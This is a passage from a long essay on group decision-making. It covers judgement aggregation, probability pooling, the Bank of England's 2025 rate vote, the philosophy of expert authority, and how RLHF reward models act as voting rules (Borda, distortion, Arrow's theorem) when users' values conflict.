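The engineers therefore have to give something up. They could vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, in which case the town evacuates, or vote only on the conclusion, in which case it stays. Both methods can look bad. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable, but each worker rejects one of these claims and so opposes the sacrifice. If they vote on the reasons, they will give up the pay rise even though none of them wants to.

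Accuracy alone does not settle which method to use. Suppose each engineer is right about each of the two flood questions 80 per cent of the time, independently. If the wall will fail, voting on the reasons leads to an evacuation about 80 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so about 70 per cent of the time. But if only one of the two reasons is true, voting on the reasons leads to a needless evacuation about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for voting on the conclusion. The choice of method therefore depends partly on how bad it is to miss a disaster compared with evacuating for nothing, which is a value judgement that an instruction to "get it right" does not include.

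Other ways to avoid the contradiction also have drawbacks. The engineers could let one of them decide whenever the majority's judgements contradict each other. They could require a bigger majority, but with three linked propositions they would need more than two-thirds to rule out a contradiction, which in a group of three means unanimity. They are not unanimous on any of the propositions here, and the water would keep rising while they failed to decide. List also proved that majority voting on each proposition is consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. The group then adopts the opinions of the person in the middle. Experts sometimes line up in this way after a discussion, but nothing guarantees it.

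### Averaging probabilities

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how confident the engineers are. Suppose Ines gives a probability of 0.9 that the water will reach the limit and 0.4 that the wall will then fail, so her chance of disaster is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Omar gives 0.4 and 0.9, which also makes 0.36. Ruth gives 0.8 for both, which makes 0.64. If a missed disaster is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as Maya thought in the tap water case, the town should evacuate whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1. All three engineers should then recommend evacuation, although Ines and Omar voted against it when asked whether disaster was more likely than not.

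Using probabilities does not remove the problem completely. Averaging the engineers' three final figures gives 0.45, but averaging their answers to each question first gives 0.7 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.49. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List develop an approach like the second, in which a group first pools its opinions on basic events, and these pooled opinions then constrain its opinions on the rest.

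The order also matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose two experts put the probability of a hypothesis at 0.2 and 0.8, and both then learn of evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Each expert updates by multiplying her odds by 4.

1. If they average first, the group starts at 0.5, which is odds of 1 to 1. The evidence makes this 4 to 1, or 0.80.
2. If they update first, the expert at 0.2 goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 1, or 0.5. The expert at 0.8 goes from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 0.94. The average is about 0.72.

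The experts have the same opinions and the same evidence in both cases. If the group would act only on a probability above 0.75, an official could determine whether it acted by choosing when to release the evidence.

Dietrich and List describe a different kind of average that avoids this problem. *Geometric pooling* multiplies the experts' probabilities for each possibility, takes a root and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two experts and one yes-or-no question, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Pooling before the evidence gives odds of √(1/4 × 4) = 1, which the evidence then raises to 4. Pooling after the evidence gives odds of √(1 × 16) = 4. The group's final probability is 0.80 in both cases.

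Geometric pooling also has a limit. If two experts both say 0.8, it gives 0.8, which is reasonable if they have studied the same evidence. But if they started from even odds and each found separate evidence, the group should be more confident than either expert, like the layperson who hears two engineers agree independently. Multiplying the odds without taking a root gives 0.94, as in her case. Dietrich and List call this *multiplicative pooling* and recommend it when the experts' information is entirely private. If the experts have read the same report, this method counts the report twice and makes the group overconfident. Most real panels share some but not all of their evidence, so they would have to work out how much overlaps before choosing a formula.

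Ordinary averaging also has advantages. It is easy to explain, and it lets a group settle one question without looking at others. When there are more than two possibilities, weighted averages are the only rules under which the group's probability for each event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group adopts any opinion that all its members share. However, each expert must have the same weight on every question. Suppose a flood engineer gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a wall holding, leaking or collapsing, and a structural engineer gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the town trusts only the flood engineer about the wall holding and only the structural engineer about a collapse, it gives each outcome a probability of 0.6. These add up to 1.2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot total more than 1. A town that wants to defer to different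 specialists on related questions needs another method.

### The Bank of England's vote in August 2025

The committee that sets interest rates in Britain has an unusually clear instruction. The government sets the Bank of England a target of 2 per cent inflation, and an act of 1998 makes the Bank responsible for meeting it. The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee vote on Bank Rate, the main interest rate. Raising the rate tends to reduce spending and inflation, but it can also lead to job losses. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025) records that in August Bank Rate was 4.25 per cent and the committee expected inflation, which had reached 3.6 per cent in June, to peak at 4 per cent in September.

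The chair proposed a cut to 4 per cent. Four members voted for it, four wanted to keep the rate at 4.25, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted 3.75. No option had a majority, so the chair asked them to choose between 4 and 4.25. Taylor voted for 4, which won five to four. *BoE Review* (2025), from the financial news service MNI, reported that the committee had never held a two-stage vote before, and that the governor could technically have used his position to settle the matter in the first round.

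In this case the result was fairly robust. The median of the nine preferred rates is 4 per cent, and the average is 4.08 per cent, which rounds to 4 if the rate moves in quarter-point steps. But with the same nine opinions, the rate would have stayed at 4.25 per cent if the committee had required a majority for a particular change in the first round and otherwise kept the old rate.

It is harder to say what they disagreed about. Most of the reasons in the minutes concern facts:

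- Members differed over how confidently they expected slower wage growth to reduce the prices of services.
- They also differed over how much spare capacity the economy had. Some thought that weak hiring would keep pushing inflation down, while others suspected that the labour market had changed and there was less slack than it seemed.
- The four who wanted no change worried that expensive food and energy would lead households and firms to expect more inflation. Taylor thought the rise in inflation came from one-off changes and a few foods, and would pass.

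Better evidence could eventually answer questions like these. But the committee must also meet its target "in a way that helps to sustain growth and employment", a requirement that does not specify how many jobs a faster return to 2 per cent is worth. The minutes mention the harm from loosening policy too quickly or too slowly, and members could agree on every forecast but still disagree about that harm.

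One such member might vote to hold the rate and another to cut it, just as Maya and Tom gave opposite advice about the tap water. But two members who agreed about the costs could also split this way if one thought persistent inflation was more likely.

Taylor's argument shows why these explanations cannot be separated using the minutes. He wanted a larger cut as insurance against weak activity and a possible recession, which could mean that he put more weight on output than his colleagues did. But a recession would also tend to push inflation below its target, a risk he mentioned too, so someone who cared only about inflation could have made much the same case. The four who voted to hold the rate also argued in terms of the target, saying that slower cuts would reduce the risk of missing it. Judging by the stated reasons, the split seems to have been mostly about facts, though an unknown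 part of it came from how members weighed the possible mistakes.

The next vote does not settle the question. *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (Bank of England, 2025) reports that in September seven members voted to keep the rate at 4 per cent and two voted to cut it to 3.75. Nobody voted to return to 4.25, but that may only mean that reversing a cut after six weeks has drawbacks of its own.

The Bank could learn more by asking each member to forecast inflation and unemployment at each possible interest rate, and then asking all nine how they would vote if one set of forecasts were correct. Any remaining split would come from how they weighed output, timing or risk. More data would not resolve that split, but the government could by saying how much unemployment it would accept to bring inflation down sooner.

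## Deciding whether expertise gives a right to decide

Suppose the engineers pool their judgements and correctly conclude that rebuilding the north junction would save the most lives. The residents also want as few deaths as possible, but they distrust the forecast and vote to rebuild the south junction. Their choice is a mistake by their own standard, and more people will die because of it. This doesn't settle whether the engineers have a right to overrule them.

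### From knowing better to ruling

An *epistocracy* is an arrangement that gives more political power to those who know more. The American philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, defends democracy against an argument for epistocracy that has three steps:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. Some people know the better answers more reliably than others do.
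3. Those people should therefore rule.

Democrats have often denied that some political answers are better than others, treating them as personal preferences, or denied that some people know much more than others about politics. A society with a shared objective can hardly deny that some answers are better, because they serve its objective better, and good track records may support the claim that some people know more. Estlund accepts both claims but denies that expertise gives anyone a right to decide. He calls the move from expertise to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*, and would ask the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from her patient's consent, not from her knowledge.

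Most people have never consented to their government either, so a democracy also needs some other basis for its authority. On Estlund's view, a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view, and a point of view can be qualified without being true. Even if the Pope does know God's will, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Some objections don't count, such as those of people who think their own race should rule the others. But a resident who remembers the engineers' last failed roundabout may reasonably doubt their forecast for the north junction, and if she does, being right does not give them authority over her.

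Estlund then has to explain why she should accept the result of a vote, which may be less accurate. Fairness is not enough, because tossing a coin between the junctions would be just as fair and much easier. He compares democracy with trial by jury. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the verdict was wrong, but the verdict would not bind him if juries did no better than chance. Estlund argues that democratic decisions bind people in the same way, because everyone with a qualified point of view can accept that the procedure has some tendency to get things right. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse consent to such a procedure, and that people who wrongly refuse are bound as if they had agreed.

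How hard the requirement is to meet depends on which doubts count as qualified. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, mentions critics who question whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified doubts. If a man who rejects the town's accident records counts as qualified, hardly any expert could meet the requirement. But if he doesn't, the engineers may say that people who reject their forecasts don't count either.

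Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund considered too few kinds of epistocracy and that his requirement does not block them all. Residents who could never agree on who is wisest might agree, for example, that nobody should vote on a junction without reading the accident figures. Lippert-Rasmussen still thinks that greater expertise does not always justify greater power, because the choice of procedure can affect which options are feasible. Suppose that if the engineers decide alone, resentful residents will stop helping at school crossings, and the best plan still available will save 5 lives. If the residents decide, they will keep helping and can choose between a plan that saves 6 lives and one that saves 8. Even the worse of these plans saves one more life than the engineers could, so even someone who cared only about road deaths could accept this as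 a reason to let the residents decide.

*Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund, 2019) compares epistocracy with interfering in somebody's private choices for her own good. Adults generally have a right to make their own mistakes, but a parent may stop a toddler from running into the road, because the child judges traffic very badly and the parent can prevent a disaster. Judging slightly better than the child would not be enough. If voters were similarly incompetent and experts would do far better, the voters' right to an equal say might also give way. The case for interfering may even be stronger with voting than with private choices, since a voter's mistakes also harm other people. Estlund argues that democrats owe an answer to this, though he does not claim that they lack one.

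### When obeying an expert serves a person's own ends

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives experts a better argument. Roughly, one person has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons he already has by following her orders than by working out for himself what to do. A shared end seems to supply such reasons. The residents already want fewer deaths, and they would serve that end better by obeying the engineers.

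Raz thought that an authority's orders should replace a person's own judgement instead of being one more thing for him to weigh. A calculation shows why this could make sense. Suppose an engineer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and a resident 60 per cent of the time, independently. They will disagree on 44 per cent of questions, and the engineer will be right in about 73 per cent of those cases. If the resident obeys her only when he agrees with her, he will be right no more often than he would have been alone, so to benefit from her knowledge he has to obey her even when he thinks she is wrong.

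Viehoff gives an example in which this kind of authority seems to need no consent. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board cannot do the resuscitation himself but can tell you how. You never agreed to take his orders. But you have a duty to try to save the passenger, and the best way to do so is to follow the doctor's directions, so you should do what he says because he says it.

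The patient in Estlund's example could refuse an operation because it was on his own body. Residents who vote on a junction are dealing with other people's lives, as is the person giving first aid on the plane, so in that respect road safety is more like the emergency on the plane. But the doctor's authority on the plane is narrow. He doesn't need to know anything about ethics, and his orders would not override a stronger duty to help another passenger.

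Bouke de Vries, in *Means-Based and Ends-Based Epistocracy*, defends a similar limit on experts' power in government. He argues that democratic legitimacy requires citizens to choose the ends of policy but does not require them to choose the means. If the public goal is to protect people from infectious diseases and compulsory vaccination is the best way to do so, a state may require vaccination even if a majority objects. The same applies to carbon taxes if they are the best protection against dangerous climate change. In a society that is already reasonably just, he would not let moral philosophers choose the ends, even if they would choose better ones.

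However, de Vries defines the "best" means as the most efficient one that is *morally acceptable*. If citizens judge whether compulsory vaccination is acceptable, they are helping to choose the means after all.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano describes a division of labour in which all citizens set their society's aims and experts decide how to achieve them. If the citizens assign the experts this task and can take it back, the experts' right to decide comes from the citizens, and the experts' knowledge is only the reason the citizens chose them.

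Anne Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends a stronger role for experts, arguing that specialised institutions can have authority over a narrow subject because of what they know. She says American agencies mostly do not fit this description, because their power comes from elected officials, who could instead have given it to a think tank run by a congressman's family. The weather service would fit if it could declare an emergency and so give the disaster agency its powers, without waiting for the president or a governor. To keep citizens involved, she would have such institutions offer them several options to choose from. The town's engineers could, for instance, reject every junction design that failed a safety standard and let the residents pick from the rest.

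### Knowing whom to obey

Although Viehoff accepts an argument much like Raz's, he thinks it rarely justifies political rule by experts. An expert's orders are supposed to make up for a person's unreliable judgment, but they cannot if that person is just as unreliable at identifying experts.

Suppose again that the resident is right 60 per cent of the time by himself and the engineer 80 per cent. He picks the real engineer with probability *q* and otherwise follows an impostor, who is right with probability *r*. Obeying whomever he picks is better than deciding for himself only if

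0.8*q* + *r*(1 − *q*) > 0.6

| How often the impostor is right | How often he must pick the real engineer |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 33% |
| 30% | more than 60% |
| never | more than 75% |

Viehoff says that people usually have to be quite a bit more reliable at identifying the expert than at answering the original question. In this example, that is true only if the impostor is right less than 30 per cent of the time. If the impostor is guessing, the resident can benefit from obeying the person he picks, even if he often picks the wrong one. But the calculation leaves out the time and effort of checking advisers.

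A further difficulty is that laws apply to nearly everyone in a territory, so most citizens would need reason to obey the same political expert. Viehoff thinks this is very unlikely, because laws usually tell people what they must do all things considered, which requires moral expertise. Anyone can check whether an eclipse came when astronomers predicted it, but a person can check a moral adviser's record only against her own moral judgement, so people with different moral views will end up with different advisers. They might agree on more general signs of good judgement, such as a lack of bias, but too many people show those signs for them to identify one expert.

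A shared end removes much of this difficulty, as Viehoff recognises in a footnote. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to minimise the spread of disease, and the best way to do so is to obey the government's chief scientist, the scientist may have authority over them. Viehoff sets this case aside because it is not a typical example of political authority. But it is very close to the case that interested Berlin, so Viehoff's argument seems to allow experts to have authority when they decide only about means.

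Residents would still have to identify those experts, using tests such as Goldman's. Anne Jeffrey is optimistic about this because she thinks non-experts generally agree about who the scientific experts are and trust their credentials. Her own complaint that an American president-elect chose a climate change denier to run the Environmental Protection Agency suggests otherwise. Viehoff suggests that climate change denial may be politically influential because it has made experts harder to identify.

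### Why saintly anarchists might still need a government

Berlin thought his saintly anarchists, who agree about every ultimate purpose, would have no political problems. James Madison, a framer of the US constitution, had similarly written that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." The philosopher Gregory Kavka rejected this view in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995). His angels are morally perfect but have limited knowledge, so they can honestly disagree, for example about how a principle applies to a particular case.

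People who shared an objective would have less to disagree about, but they could still disagree about facts. Two saints who both want as few deaths as possible may each be convinced that the other's plan for a road junction will kill people. Each then has a strong reason not to concede, because they share that objective.

Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, summarise what Kavka thinks would happen next:

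1. Many angels would settle their disputes by discussion and compromise.
2. A few would care about other principles more than about agreement, and would settle only on their own terms. Kavka calls them "uncompromisers".
3. Uncompromisers would defeat compromisers whenever they met.
4. Angels tend to adopt strategies that work, so uncompromisers would become more common until they mostly faced one another and disputes dragged on.
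5. A government could impose a settlement. People would also be readier to accept a compromise if they could rely on others having to keep to it.

The fourth step depends on how bad an unresolved dispute is. Suppose each angel scores the outcome of a dispute by how well it fits her own view of what is right. Two compromisers get 5 each. When an uncompromiser meets a compromiser, the uncompromiser gets 10 and the compromiser gets 0. If two uncompromisers reach a stand-off and get 1 each, refusing to compromise is the better strategy against both types, and it will spread as Kavka predicts. But if a stand-off is worse than giving in, say −5 each, compromisers do better once uncompromisers are common, and the population would settle at half of each.

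Brennan and Freiman doubt that truly good people would trample over others to get their way. They think honest disputes could go to private arbitrators, as some pay disputes between baseball players and their teams already do. They add that a state might even make things worse by giving people who refuse to compromise something to fight over. Since the evidence is speculative on both sides, they say, the moral presumption against coercion favours doing without a state. Kavka had anticipated the point about arbitration. He argued that angels who cared more about other values than about keeping promises would either not promise to accept the arbitrator's ruling or break the promise when those values were at stake. Forcing them to comply would amount to government. Chahboun (2024), in *The moral benefits of coercion*, argues instead that the state benefits even morally perfect people by placing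 fewer demands on their wills.

Whether or not the saints need a police force, they seem to need rulings they will follow even when they think those rulings are wrong. Berlin leaves out this need when he claims that they would have only technical questions.

Even morally perfect people who knew all the facts would have to coordinate. Raz argued that a society of angels would need law, partly for this reason. Suppose a flooded town has two bridges. People must leave by one so that ambulances can come in by the other, and engineers have shown that either bridge would work equally well for either purpose. If ten drivers each choose a bridge at random, the chance that they all choose the same one is 1 in 512. More study won't help them, because neither bridge is the better way out until people expect everyone else to use it. Somebody has to announce which one to use, and a mayor who knows nothing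 about bridges can do this as well as an engineer, as long as everyone hears him and expects the others to comply. So people who agree on an end may still face a choice that evidence cannot settle, even though they have no dispute about values.

Coordination can therefore give an office authority regardless of what its holder knows. Viehoff thinks this is also a reason to put competent people in such offices. If everyone already follows the mayor's instructions in a flood, they will be safer with a mayor who understands floods, even if they can't tell that she does, though whoever chooses the mayor must be able to tell. Viehoff doesn't think this gives experts a right to the job, since a town could honour their knowledge in another way, such as with a prize. He also suspects that many offices owe part of their authority to people having chosen the holder as equals. If so, a town that chose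 its mayor by examination instead of election might get a cleverer mayor but leave fewer people with a reason to obey her.

### Experts with aims of their own

So far the engineers have wanted what the residents want. Suppose instead that the town hires consultants for a fee of 10 per cent of construction costs. A new roundabout would cost £3 million and save 4 lives, while a lower speed limit would cost £50,000 and save 5. The consultants would earn £300,000 from the roundabout and £5,000 from the speed limit. If the residents cannot check the forecasts, they may end up with the roundabout, even though the consultants know the speed limit is better.

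Paying for results can help, but it creates other temptations. Consultants who received bonuses based on how much accidents fell from the previous year could earn a good income by repainting the lines at junctions that had just had an unusually bad year, since accidents there would probably fall anyway.

Power also attracts people who only look like experts. Viehoff imagines a society where people obey anyone with a certain feature, such as a particular diploma, without knowing that it is supposed to indicate expertise. Because office brings money and respect, people will try to get the diploma without learning the subject. The diploma will gradually become a less reliable sign of expertise, and people who never knew why they trusted it will not notice. A parent can teach a child when to stop obeying, but officials who owe their power to the diploma have little reason to tell the public that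 it has become worthless.

Anne Jeffrey thinks some agencies would work better if presidents no longer appointed their directors and professional communities assessed the directors' qualifications. She cites the American disaster agency's slow response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, under a director whom many people considered too inexperienced. Her proposal would probably keep out presidents' unqualified political friends. But professions have their own interests. Road builders, for example, might well choose a director who favors building roads.

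### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that unelected people hold too much government power. *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, his article for The Regulatory Review, summarises his principles for when a democracy should hand decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. He writes that the case for giving power to independent agencies "cannot be expertise", because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

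Tucker thinks the best reason to delegate to independent officials is that they can make promises people will believe. A government that promises low inflation but also controls interest rates will be tempted to cut rates just before an election to create a short boom. If firms and workers expect this, they will raise prices and wages in advance, and inflation may rise even if the government meant to keep its promise. Central bankers who don't have to win elections find it easier to resist that temptation. This reason for delegating doesn't depend on their knowing more economics than the government.

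Tucker's main conditions for delegating power in this way are:

- The objective has wide support among the public and across political parties, and the elected legislature has set it after public debate.
- It is clear enough for people to monitor whether the agency achieves it.
- The officials' professional and public reputation depends on achieving it.
- The agency does not make big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses.

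The second and third conditions also help when officials have their own aims. An official who cares mainly about her reputation will still work towards the objective if everyone can see whether she has met it. If she has several vague objectives, she can nearly always claim success at one of them. Tucker says many independent regulators are in this position.

His first condition resembles Berlin's, and few policies meet it. Hardly anybody calls for high and unstable inflation, but people disagree deeply about environmental policy, so he doubts that an independent agency should control it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has to trade off competing values, so he thinks politicians should keep some control over it. But according to Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, he also thinks some agencies responsible for keeping the financial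 system resilient may have too little protection from political pressure.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. A change in interest rates moves money between savers and borrowers, and no formula determines when such an effect becomes a "big" choice. Tucker accepts that no neat boundary separates politics from administration, and says people can decide what counts as political only through politics.

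By these conditions, the town should not give its engineers control of the roads just because they know more about junctions. They could advise, and the council could decide. The case for an independent road board would be stronger if councillors repeatedly promised to fix the most dangerous junctions first but, before each election, spent the money in the district with the closest contest. The board could publish how many road deaths it expected each year and how many occurred. But if the plan that saved the most lives would leave one district's dangerous junctions untouched for a decade, the board should return the decision to the council.

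## Applying the tests to AI systems that serve people with conflicting values

Berlin said that experts or machines could settle technical questions. An AI system could do this for the town by forecasting how many lives each junction plan would save. But millions of people also ask AI systems for advice or let them act on their behalf, and those people do not share an objective. While a forecasting system only has to deal with means, a chatbot that serves everybody also has to handle conflicts between its users' ends, whether or not its makers planned for this.

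### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute gives AI models and people the same questions about future events. In October 2025 it reported that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These scores are equivalent to being off by about 28 and 32 percentage points on every question. The best models already outperformed the general public, and the Institute projected from past progress that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.5, so the gap may have closed.

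A good record on questions about what will happen is some reason to trust a model, as it would be for an engineer. But the town has a different question, which is what would happen *if* it rebuilt one junction and not another. The council could test how well a model answers that by recording its forecasts beside those of the engineers and the bus drivers. Asking the same model a hundred times would add little, because copies of one model probably share most of their mistakes, like engineers who all rely on the same traffic model. Even a perfect forecast would not give the system a right to decide which junction to rebuild.

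### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Developers can rarely write down everything that makes an answer good, but people can often say which of two answers they prefer. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI laboratories use a technique based on such judgements, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps:

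1. People called annotators see a question and two possible answers, and each picks the answer they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives every answer one score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers predicts, as well as possible, how often people choose one over the other.
3. They then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before.

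The usual formula for the second step is

chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If 60 per cent of annotators choose A, the scores fit their choices when A's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This is also the right weight for a yes-or-no vote from an expert who is correct 60 per cent of the time.

The third step can magnify a small gap. Suppose the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often. After ideal training, the odds of A are 1.5 raised to a power that depends on how weak the penalty is. The chatbot gives A 60 per cent of the time if the power is 1, 88 per cent if it is 5, and 98 per cent if it is 10. Apart from the penalty, the chatbot is trained only to raise the score, so the score works as a single objective even if the annotators never had one.

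### Whether disagreement is noise

Pooling judgements into one score makes sense when a question has a correct answer. If annotators disagree about whether a sum is right, some of them have made a mistake, and a large group will usually correct it. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, RLHF also treats conflicting value judgements as noisy observations of one shared standard.

This suits a monist who thinks people rank two answers differently because they misjudge how much of the one good each contains. It doesn't suit every monist, since on a desire theory two users can want different things without either being mistaken. Pluralists object that one annotator may value frankness more and another kindness, without either having overlooked anything. If so, hiring more annotators would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't show which of them to follow.

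Researchers seldom say which view they hold. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

A Canadian project shows how disagreement can disappear during training. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year process in which 30 community organisations helped improve an image generator's pictures of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. The data contained 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used majority voting to turn judgements on several criteria into one preferred image per pair. People chose the new model's pictures more often than the old one's, but often had no preference. Mushkani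 thinks these neutral answers may reflect balanced trade-offs or real disagreement, which a forced choice between two images would hide.

### A majority with little at stake

Suppose a chatbot can give one of two answers to a common question, and we can measure how much each answer is worth to each user on one scale from 0 to 1.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 1 | 0.9 |
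| 40% of users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If each user reports only which answer they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40. But the average value of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, and the average value of B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. B has the higher average because the majority loses only 0.1 each if the chatbot gives B instead of A, while the minority gains 1 each. B is also better by the maximin rule, since nobody gets less than 0.9 from it.

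*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to advise American school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. If the chatbot learns from these customers' choices, it will mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little time but may leave poorer students unaware that they could afford college.

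More votes of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Suppose instead that A is worth 1 and B worth 0 to the majority, while A is worth 0.9 and B worth 1 to the minority. The vote is again 60 to 40, but A now has a much higher average value, 0.96 to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always identify the answer with the higher average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. Collecting more information from each person might help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator can reveal how different kinds of people rank the answers. The time people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

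### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that when annotators disagree, RLHF resembles the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. Their result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

If the reward model predicts too few wins for answer A, raising A's score makes the predictions fit better, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score does. Training therefore stops when A's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

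With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. Adding answers can change the result, even if nobody changes their mind about A and B. Suppose the developers add a third answer, C. The majority ranks the three answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. Then suppose the developers also add a reworded copy of A that everybody thinks is very slightly worse than the original.

| Answers compared | Share won by A | Share won by B | Highest score |
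|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | A |
| A, B and C | 60% | 70% | B |
| A, B, C and a near-copy of A | 73% | 60% | A |

Adding C helps B because everyone prefers B to C. This benefits the minority in this case, and Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count generally favours compromises over answers that divide people. But adding the copy of A reverses the result. Chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the winner may depend on how often each answer happened to appear in the sample. Developers can correct for this by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but they then have to decide which answers count as close.

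Users can also gain by lying. If C is available without the copy of A, members of the majority could pretend to prefer C to B. B would then win only 40 per cent of its comparisons and C 50 per cent, so A would come first with 60 per cent.

Developers can change the voting rule before training starts. Some replace each set of votes with the majority's choice, so that 60 to 40 counts the same as 100 to 0. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Among A, B and C, A wins both its contests, so it gets the highest score instead of B. An engineer might make this change to clean up the data without realising that it determines whose preference prevails.

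### How far RLHF can fall short of the best average

In the 60/40 example, everybody votes for the better answer however small the difference. Real people are less consistent when they hardly care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a user chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k* × (value of A − value of B)))

where *k* measures how reliably people notice small differences. When *k* is low, members of the majority often choose B by chance, because they barely prefer A.

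| *k* | Majority's votes for A | Minority's votes for A | All votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |

B now wins unless *k* is above about 16. The inconsistency in people's votes gives the developers some evidence of how strongly those people feel, which perfectly consistent votes would not.

This evidence is not always enough. Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average the method achieves. In the original 60/40 example, the best average is 0.94 and choosing A achieves 0.60, a ratio of about 1.6. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about *k*/2 when *k* is large. With *k* at 10, any method will achieve at most about a fifth of the best average for some population.

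RLHF's worst-case distortion is roughly *k* or more, even without the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially as *k* rises, or have no limit if developers choose the pairs of answers in certain ways. An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* gets close to the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. Developers train the chatbot, without using scores, to give a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote.

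A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse answer in some cases. With consistent voters choosing among A, B and C, Nash learning would choose A, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40, while RLHF would choose B, which is much better on average. The bounds describe the worst populations, so they don't show how much welfare real users lose. A sequel by Oko, Haghtalab and others, listed in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), describes RLHF in its title as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

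Even a method that served the annotators well might not serve the public well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that companies may hire contractors who are not typical of society. It also notes that some research connecting the alternatives with voting theory is preliminary.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Someone might hope to avoid all these faults by finding a better voting rule. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 limits what any such rule can do. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn every possible combination of people's rankings into one complete and consistent ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

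- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- **Independence.** How the group ranks X against Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- **No dictator.** There is no person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

Majority voting on each pair meets these conditions, but it does not always produce a consistent ranking. If one user ranks three answers X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A reward model gives all three answers the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the users disagree or find the answers equally good.

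A reward model always produces a consistent ranking. With unlimited data and free choice of scores, it also satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, so Arrow's theorem implies that it must violate independence. It did so when the majority lied about C, because they changed only where they ranked C, but A moved from below B to above it.

Real reward models can violate unanimity too. They calculate scores from features that many answers share, such as length or tone, so one answer's score affects the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple model of this kind that fits all the comparisons as well as it can may still score one answer below another when every annotator prefers the first.

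Arrow's theorem does not show that all rules are equally bad, or that a chatbot cannot serve people who disagree. It leaves several ways out:

- A rule can use more than rankings. Averaging the values in the 60/40 table meets all three conditions, but somebody first has to measure those values on a scale that is the same for everyone.
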